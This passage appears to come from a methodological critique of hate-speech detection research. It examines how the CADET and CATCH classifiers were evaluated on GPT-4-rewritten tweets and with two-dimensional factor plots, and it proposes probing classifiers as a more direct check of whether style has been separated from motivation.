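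CADET flagged more of the rewrites than any other system, but it still missed about 39% of them. The scored rewrites were all hateful, so a program that flags everything would again get a perfect score. GPT-4 had also rewritten hateful tweets as harmless ones, and the team used these to check that the classifiers weren't flagging all rewritten text, but left them out of the scores. Including them would have made this a much better test, because GPT-4 wrote both kinds of rewrite, on similar topics.

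The test also doesn't measure invariance directly, because it doesn't compare the predictions for each rewrite and its original. A classifier that flags 61% of the rewritten tweets would be perfectly consistent if it flagged only the originals of those same tweets, but not if it flagged every original.

### What the factors contain

As further evidence that the split works, Zhao and colleagues plotted the four factors in two dimensions. Hateful and harmless posts form separate groups in the plot of the motivation factor but largely overlap in the other three. Training on the hate label would produce this pattern anyway, since that label directly shapes only the motivation factor. The plots don't show that style is absent from this factor.

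Sheth and colleagues show similar plots for CATCH, in which posts from different platforms overlap more than they do for other systems. These plots are more relevant because platform is the variable the classifier should ignore. But reducing hundreds of numbers to two can hide differences a classifier could still use.

A more direct check is to train a small classifier to predict style from the motivation factor alone, separately for hateful and harmless posts. If it does no better than chance, the factor probably contains little information about style. If it does well, CADET has not separated motivation from style. The same check would work for the target factor, which seems weak in the two cases the paper discusses. CADET predicts the right target in both, but with probabilities of only about 1% and 10%.
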